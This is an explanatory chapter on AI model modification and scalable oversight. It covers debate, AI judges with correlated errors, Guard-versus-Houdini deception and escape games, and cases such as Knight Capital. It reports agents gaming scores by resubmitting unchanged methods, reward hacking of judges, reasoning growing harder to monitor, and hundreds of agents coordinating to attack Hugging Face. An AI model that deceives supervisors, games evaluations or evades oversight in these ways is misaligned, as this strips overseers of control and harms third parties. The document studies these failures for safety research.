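Wang and colleagues used a related technique to find out what had changed in their misaligned models. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler features, and found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and strengthened each one in the original model. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening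 it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The feature also gave an early warning, since its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the behavioral test still showed no misalignment. A supervisor monitoring the feature could therefore investigate before anything visible went wrong. But the researchers already knew what misbehavior they were looking for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. Finding an unknown fault without such a comparison would be much harder.

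Steering is a less dependable way to repair a model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features to return misaligned models to nearly normal rates of misalignment, and to make normal models misaligned at rates of up to 62%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned 70-billion-weight model toward honesty only reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

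An edit that works in one model can also do harm in another. Li and colleagues found the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on flawed code, but removing it from a version of the same model trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment. The two versions had started from identical weights, so even closely related models may need separate diagnosis after different edits.

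### Automated repair of known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find better ways to train faults out of models. It covered ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results but could not copy behavior from a stronger model.

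Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore get 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so an agent scored zero unless it improved the model on every one. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. They then checked the results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

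The leading method improved scores on the unseen benchmark for all ten faults, and the selected methods did better than the original models in almost all the simulated conversations. But in two runs on flattery with the full system, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. When agents had only one benchmark to work on, their improvements didn't generalize.

The agents also beat 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person, so an organization could afford many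 attempts.

Another experiment used a slightly weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its safety training. After training on Sonnet's best set of about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on the simulated conversations, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. This is impressive for so little data, but the score covers only the ten faults under study, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

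All of this depends on a good test for the fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research lacks such tests, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that people can already measure. They also expect harder faults to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each attempted repair much slower to test. Repairs could then fall behind improvements in ability, which can often be tested more quickly.

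### Agents that rewrite their own programs

An agent can also modify itself by editing the program around its model. The Gödel machine, an older theoretical design, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each cycle it selects one as a parent, and the parent edits a copy of its own code, perhaps adding a better tool for searching files. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it meets the system's criteria, it enters the archive and may become a parent. Otherwise, the system discards it. The archive holds many agents, not just the current best, so the search can return to an old design that turns out to have more potential. This is search as described earlier, except that the agent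 proposing each change has some understanding of the code.

The agents modify code but not the model's weights. They also can't alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, so the process is only partly self-improving. Several successors relax these limits or work better within them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the success of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while it works. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable too.

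The program surrounding a model can greatly affect its results even when the weights stay fixed. In the experiment on flattery, when Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the agents shared results, the fraction of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the initial literature review reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so these figures are rough. At $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors, so researchers could afford to try many versions of the program.

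Any system that keeps whichever modified agents score best will also keep some that scored well only by luck. Suppose that random variation in a test has a standard deviation of two percentage points and that none of 150 modified agents is better than the original. The best of them will still appear to be about five points better. Agents may exploit this variation deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. They excluded the cheating attempts from their results, but a self-modifying system without such checks could base its next version on a cheating attempt.

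Edits to a program are easier to supervise than edits to weights, because a person can read the changed lines, see that an agent has gained access to the internet, and block that permission without retraining anything. Reading the changes becomes less useful if the system makes thousands of edits a day or is allowed to rewrite the code that records them.

### What imprecise changes mean for speed and correction

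Current models are easy to change but hard to change precisely, unless good tests exist for both the intended effect and the likely side effects. This imprecision may slow progress less than one might expect. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 short completions for each model they tested. A developer who did the same at eight points during training would have 5,760 completions to score. This would take a person 96 hours at one a minute, but an AI judge could do it quickly. Developers can therefore check for known side effects quickly, and unknown ones delay them only if they wait for those effects to appear.

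Davidson's faster scenario, in which improvements take effect without full retraining, is plausible for abilities that developers can test quickly, such as solving programming problems. It is much less plausible for good judgment over weeks of independent work, because both the improvement and any harm take a long time to measure.

Because models are easy to modify, supervisors can suppress a fault with a small set of examples, but someone else with access to the weights may be able to bring it back just as easily. Corrective training may also leave the fault in place under conditions that nobody has tested. The only precise correction is to delete the modified model and return to a saved copy of the old weights. This requires supervisors to notice the problem while they still control every running copy, and to give up whatever the modification had improved.

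## Experiments on supervising more capable systems

Faults are harder to notice in a model that is more capable than its supervisors. Researchers study this problem by asking a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, to assess a stronger system's work on tasks whose answers the researchers know but don't show the judge. They then compare how often the judge is right with and without a given method of supervision.

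Some experiments put the judge at a disadvantage by withholding information. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles that their AI advisers could cite. Other experiments show the judge the whole task but use a less capable judge. This is closer to supervising a superintelligence, because the supervisors might have every file and still be unable to follow the work. Neither kind of experiment can include work that nobody can check.

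### How the capability gap affects supervision

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well models of different strengths supervise one another. They had up to 14 language models play four games in which a "Guard" supervises and a "Houdini" tries to deceive the Guard or escape. The models took both roles.

They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the Guard has rating *G* and the Houdini has rating *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

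1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in every game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability. They expected skill to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, and to level off once it plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern.

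The table gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when the Houdini's general score is 400 points higher.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two debaters argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a program's ordinary tests don't reveal | 10.0% |
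| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company during five simulated months | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, so the game's high success rate doesn't show that it is the safest. The researchers also had to extend their fitted lines to calculate the rates for a 400-point gap, because the strongest model scored only 274 points above the weakest on Chatbot Arena. The Houdinis were following instructions to deceive or escape in simplified games. The results are reasonable evidence that a wider gap makes supervision harder, but weak evidence about how often supervision would fail in practice.

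The results also depended on the type of task. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code they improved more as Houdinis, but only because they wrote more working backdoors. Guards were no more likely to miss a working backdoor from a strong model than one from a weak model.

### Chains of supervisors

Engels and colleagues also studied chains like the one Armstrong proposed, in which each system checks a slightly stronger one. A chain replaces one large capability gap with several small ones, so each check is more likely to succeed, but the chain works only if every check does.

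Suppose supervising is the easier role, so a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose also that people want to supervise a system 800 points above their first trusted Guard. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the formula gives these results.

| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
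| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are much better than one, but with ten the accumulated risk outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, chaining lowers the chance of success. A single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two checks across 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6% of the time.

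In three of the four games, Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps rose with the size of the gap. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for large ones. The success rates in the earlier table already assume the best number of steps, so chaining can't improve on them. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a system that deceives its supervisor at one step would supervise the next, which could make later failures much more likely.

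Supervisors may have to repeat the whole process whenever developers produce a stronger system. If each round has a chance *p* of failing permanently and the rounds are a time τ apart, Engels and colleagues calculate that people have an even chance of still being in control after

τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*).

With a 10% risk of failure per round, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 6.6 rounds. Those rounds would take more than six years if developers produced a new generation every year, but less than seven months if they produced one every month. A faster takeoff would therefore shorten the time before a likely failure even if each round were no riskier.

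### Debates with human judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct.

Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this situation. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, gave judges the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains may therefore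 have come from debaters quoting useful passages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

The most recent large test with people modestly supports debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate.

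Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group started below chance (50%) and finished not far above it. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, too few to establish a real difference between their final scores.

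Combining several people's judgments helped more. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, individual judges who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only about 28% of the sample. A supervisor could accept those verdicts more readily and examine the rest further, but a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

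### Debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. The models in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. This complicates large-scale supervision, because AI judges are far more plentiful than human ones. The study used 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 AI ones.

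*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such uneven results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it would otherwise reject. The experiments covered five pairs of models. In one pair, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the logic problems alone and the judge could solve 12.5%.

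Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, which is valuable because training a model on approvals of wrong answers would reward its mistakes.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two critic-judge pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking of their own once there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. They also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so longer debates added little. Before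 relying on debate, a developer could test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

A judge faces a harder test when developers train the stronger system to win its approval. Such training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors and gets higher scores for worse work. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without debate, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers eventually fell. When the training also included a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

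Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain from debate is small, but accuracy also stayed high as training continued. That is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues note that in a similar 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues found worsening reward hacking, with critics using spurious objections to win. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the models. That is plausible, but the difference between the two results shows how much they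 depend on the details of training.

The judge in Kenton's experiment saw the solutions and critiques but not the reasoning the model wrote before them. Supervisors who can read such reasoning have another way to notice deception or mistakes. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra calls keeping written reasoning open to monitoring a core research goal. But according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the overview also reports that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

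### Supervisors that make the same mistakes

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same faults, they jointly miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, if ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

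0.01 + 0.09ρ.

A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%, and even a correlation of 0.1 almost doubles it, to 1.9%.

AI models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages aren't values of ρ, because they count only questions that both models got wrong. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

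An AI judge with no answer key can fail by approving a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers they didn't know as wrong. A weak judge could therefore discourage a stronger system from giving its best answers.

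Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models were after correcting for the agreement their accuracy alone would produce. Nine judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher scores, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%).

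Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, independent checkers will get harder to find just as people depend more on AI checkers. The evidence covers only multiple-choice tests, though, and doesn't establish why the mistakes converge.

Differences between models also helped in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models gained more from supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own. On average, the stronger models' accuracy rose 7.4 percentage points from 75.1%, surpassing that of their supervisors. A weaker supervisor can therefore be useful if it knows things the stronger model doesn't.

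In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the issues they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. But about a quarter of the issues AI reviewers raised were unlike any raised by human reviewers, so an AI reviewer may add more to a panel of people than to a panel of other AI reviewers.

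The supervisors in Shulman's plan are trusted copies of a single model, which would be an extreme case of similar reviewers. Carro and colleagues tested something close to this by having seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate. They told some copies to start from true beliefs and others from false ones. Accuracy fell slightly during the discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with different personas, improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

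The copies sometimes gave in to the majority even when it was wrong. In panels of three, a lone correct judge switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. Expanding the panels from three to seven didn't significantly improve their accuracy. When many copies are used as supervisors, collecting their verdicts separately may therefore work better than letting them reach a consensus.

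### Reviewing time and volume

Most of these experiments test gaps in capability. The judge usually considers one case at a time, with no others waiting and no system that keeps working while the judge decides. A judge who does well under these conditions might still fail to keep up with many fast copies.

Debate might reduce the time that each case takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that in an idealized debate the judge needs to inspect very little. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a single step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge has to read at most

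log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. If real work were like this, the fraction *q* of working time that review takes would shrink as tasks got longer. Review would then slow fast systems much less than the earlier calculations suggested.

But this requires a debater who can find the error and a task that breaks down into steps that are each plainly right or wrong. The judgments people find hardest, such as whether a business plan is wise, rarely break down that way. In Carro's experiment, debates were at most 600 words, which takes two or three minutes to read. Individual judges were still wrong about 42% of the time, and a low *q* is of little use at that error rate.

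*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses operators' ability to save and restore a digital mind. The supervisor returns the system to the same saved state before each question, so it can't use earlier questions to adapt its answers. In a proof of concept with simple calculations on images of handwritten digits, checking took less work than doing the calculation directly only for the largest calculations. In those cases, the system proving its answer did about 60 times as much work as the direct calculation required. The experiment also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the system. This could be a good exchange if machine time is plentiful and human time is scarce, but the paper doesn't show that the method works for the decisions of a real AI agent.

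Too many requests can also make reviewers less careful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that use AI agents, warns of "oversight saturation", in which overloaded reviewers start to trust the system too much or approve its work by reflex. This may begin long before anything fails, without anyone noticing.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. The reviewers, apparently AI models working from written instructions, checked drafts from a system with an error rate of 30%. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In the experiment's assumed units, the over-trusting reviewers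 saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the errors they missed added 135 minutes per draft later.

Across all versions of the experiment, whenever a reviewer looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, they corrected the figure. The reviewers were able to catch these errors, so they missed them because they checked too little. The experiment varied what reviewers believed about the error rate, but it didn't vary how many drafts they had or how quickly new ones arrived. To test those effects directly, researchers could give the same reviewers more drafts per hour and count how many more errors they missed.

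## How people supervise fast and numerous systems in practice

Some organizations already run systems that work faster, or produce more, than people can check. Financial markets have used them for years. Most trading programs follow fairly simple rules and nobody would call them minds, but they act in fractions of a second, and regulators have investigated their failures. Newer evidence comes from a software company that now produces most of its code with AI, and from a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

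### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, led the fall. According to the regulators' final report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading got heavier, even when collapsing prices were the cause.

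By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and waiting buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to follow. Duffy (2010) of CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, told the Senate that it dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second.

The exchange's software then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the US regulators of futures and share trading (the CFTC and SEC), this mechanism guards against chains of automatic sales. Investors often leave stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The software pauses trading if the orders about to take effect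 would move the E-mini's price more than six points in either direction.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices steadied. In the 23 minutes after the low point, the E-mini rose 6.4%.

A five-second trading pause is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, but long enough for other traders' programs to submit buy orders. The recovery doesn't prove that the pause worked, since prices might have recovered anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every trade and the account behind it, found that the fastest traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by beating slower traders to the few remaining buy orders. They favor short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, rather than taxes or limits on fast traders.

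The five-second pause covered only the E-mini. The New York Stock Exchange separately slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast, but other exchanges went on trading the same share. CME Group reports that the New York exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders went to other exchanges, and at 2:47:54 an Accenture share sold for one cent. CME Group has an interest in this comparison because it makes CME's own pause look good. CFTC and SEC staff recorded both the view that the slowdowns sent orders to places with fewer buyers and the view that they brought buyers in.

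The US also had market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all share trading after a large enough fall. None took effect that day, according to the final report as quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The SEC then worked with the exchanges to pause trading in individual shares after large price moves.

Exchanges could also undo some of the damage. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. Supervisors of AI agents often can't reverse what an agent has done, for example when it has emailed a confidential file to a stranger.

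### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The 2010 crash arose among thousands of separate traders. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. Knight's case is closer to the problem of an owner supervising a digital mind. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives a detailed account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

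Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed a new version on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked his work. When a new kind of order arrived on August 1, it activated an old function on the eighth server that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

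Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but these emails weren't designed as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from other sources, so although staff could see that something was wrong, they couldn't quickly tell where the new positions came from.

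Suspecting the new version, they then removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began to make the same mistake as the eighth. So returning a faulty model to a saved copy, as advised earlier, is safe only if the saved copy still works with whatever has changed around it since. Giving every copy the same untested correction can also make them all fail at once.

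### Why stopping is easier than judging

Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second. If a person needed 30 seconds to judge each one, keeping up would have taken about 44,000 people.

An automatic limit could have stopped Knight's orders without anyone having to step in. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, eventually reached $6.65 billion, growing by nearly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a working limit of $2 million would have stopped the program in about a second, and one of $200 million within a minute and a half. One of Knight's other trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, so the company knew how to build one.

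An operator can decide to stop trading just by seeing that a number has left its normal range, whereas judging a trade requires knowing what it was for. People still have to find the fault before they restart the system, but the damage doesn't grow while they look. A mistaken halt also tends to do little harm, since a halt can be as short as the E-mini's, which lasted five seconds.

The same approach could save a great deal of labor with digital minds. Suppose 1,000 copies run day and night and each stops unnecessarily once every 1,000 hours, which makes one false alarm an hour. If a person needs half an hour to clear each alarm, clearing them all takes 84 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs, compared with the 4,200 people needed to check everything the copies did in the earlier example.

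But halts work only for harm that shows up in a number someone is tracking. Price and position size work well in trading. For an AI agent, an operator could count the money it spends, the files it deletes or the outside computers it contacts. None of these counts would reveal an agent that did a normal amount of work and got an important part of it wrong. The thresholds also have to be right, and those of the market-wide circuit breakers in 2010 were evidently too high to help.

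Since July 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market. Brokers must also keep a written description of these controls, review them regularly and have their chief executive certify them every year. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's software failed.

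Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. The assessors mostly listed the controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order-sending program failed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. It should have stated that the controls complied, but he didn't notice the difference. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

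A legal duty to supervise can therefore produce a lot of paperwork and little supervision. Inspectors could learn more by sending bad orders to a test version of the system and seeing whether it stops. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule, less than 3% of what the fault had already cost the company. That loss gave Knight a far stronger reason to prevent a repeat than the penalty did. A developer whose AI system mainly harmed other people would not have this reason, and a penalty of that size would do little to replace it.

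### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Faulty software often doesn't immediately change any number a supervisor could watch, so companies rely on people to read the code. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, sets of proposed edits that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the product. AI now produces pull requests much faster than people did.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-term evidence about what happens next. It studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

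| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer therefore rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the company's total output rose to 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. By these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, because the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32% of a much larger total.

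The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve a good change without comment after reading it closely, but it's unlikely that all the additional work needed no comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and given it to the same number of changes as before.

Spending more didn't remove this limit. The company's spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Developers could buy more AI output within days, but the company couldn't add experienced reviewers that quickly. It kept up by letting some changes skip human review, including through automatic approval late in the study.

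Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. AI-written changes were merged about as often as others by the same author in the same month. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, and reviewers commented on them slightly more. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

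These measures are fairly weak. He and colleagues point out that a high merge rate means little once approval has become lenient or automatic. They call the merge rate essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%, an increase of two thirds. Reviewers may have been rejecting more bad work, which would be good news, or developers may have been starting more changes that they later abandoned. Changes are reverted only after someone notices a fault, so if one change in 10,000 opened a security hole that hackers found two years later, every figure in the table would look the same.

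The study did not measure defects, service failures or how hard the new code will be to maintain. He and colleagues estimate that developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without records of the bugs, nobody can tell whether AI was fixing old ones or people were fixing new ones. The study also did not measure how many faults the AI reviewers caught. If they tend to miss AI programmers' mistakes, as the experiments on correlated errors suggest they might, their reviews are a poor substitute for the human reviews they replaced.

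The gain in output is also partly uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and other things changed at the company in the same months. The preferred estimate in He et al. is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Other companies may see smaller gains, because this one had no limits on AI spending and plenty of new code, where the gains were largest. The strain on reviewers is easier to establish because it follows from simple counts, whatever caused the extra work.

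He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. This seems right, because a company that can't review everything has to leave some changes unread, and it will choose them better by considering what each one could break than by letting tired reviewers decide.

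### Hundreds of agents in five days

The company knew about every one of those pull requests, despite their number. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents produced tens of thousands of messages that were not supposed to exist. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

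OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills, each meant to work alone. On the evening of July 8, some of them began exchanging messages. About 1,200 took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. On July 11, agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 joined in. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

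Reading the messages as they arrived would have been feasible. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages take about 583 hours to read, which is five days' work for about 15 people working eight hours a day. OpenAI could easily have afforded that many readers. In practice it would have needed more, because July 11 and 12 were a weekend and agents keep running on weekends. Thirty seconds is also optimistic, since about 6,000 of the items were files and METR found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

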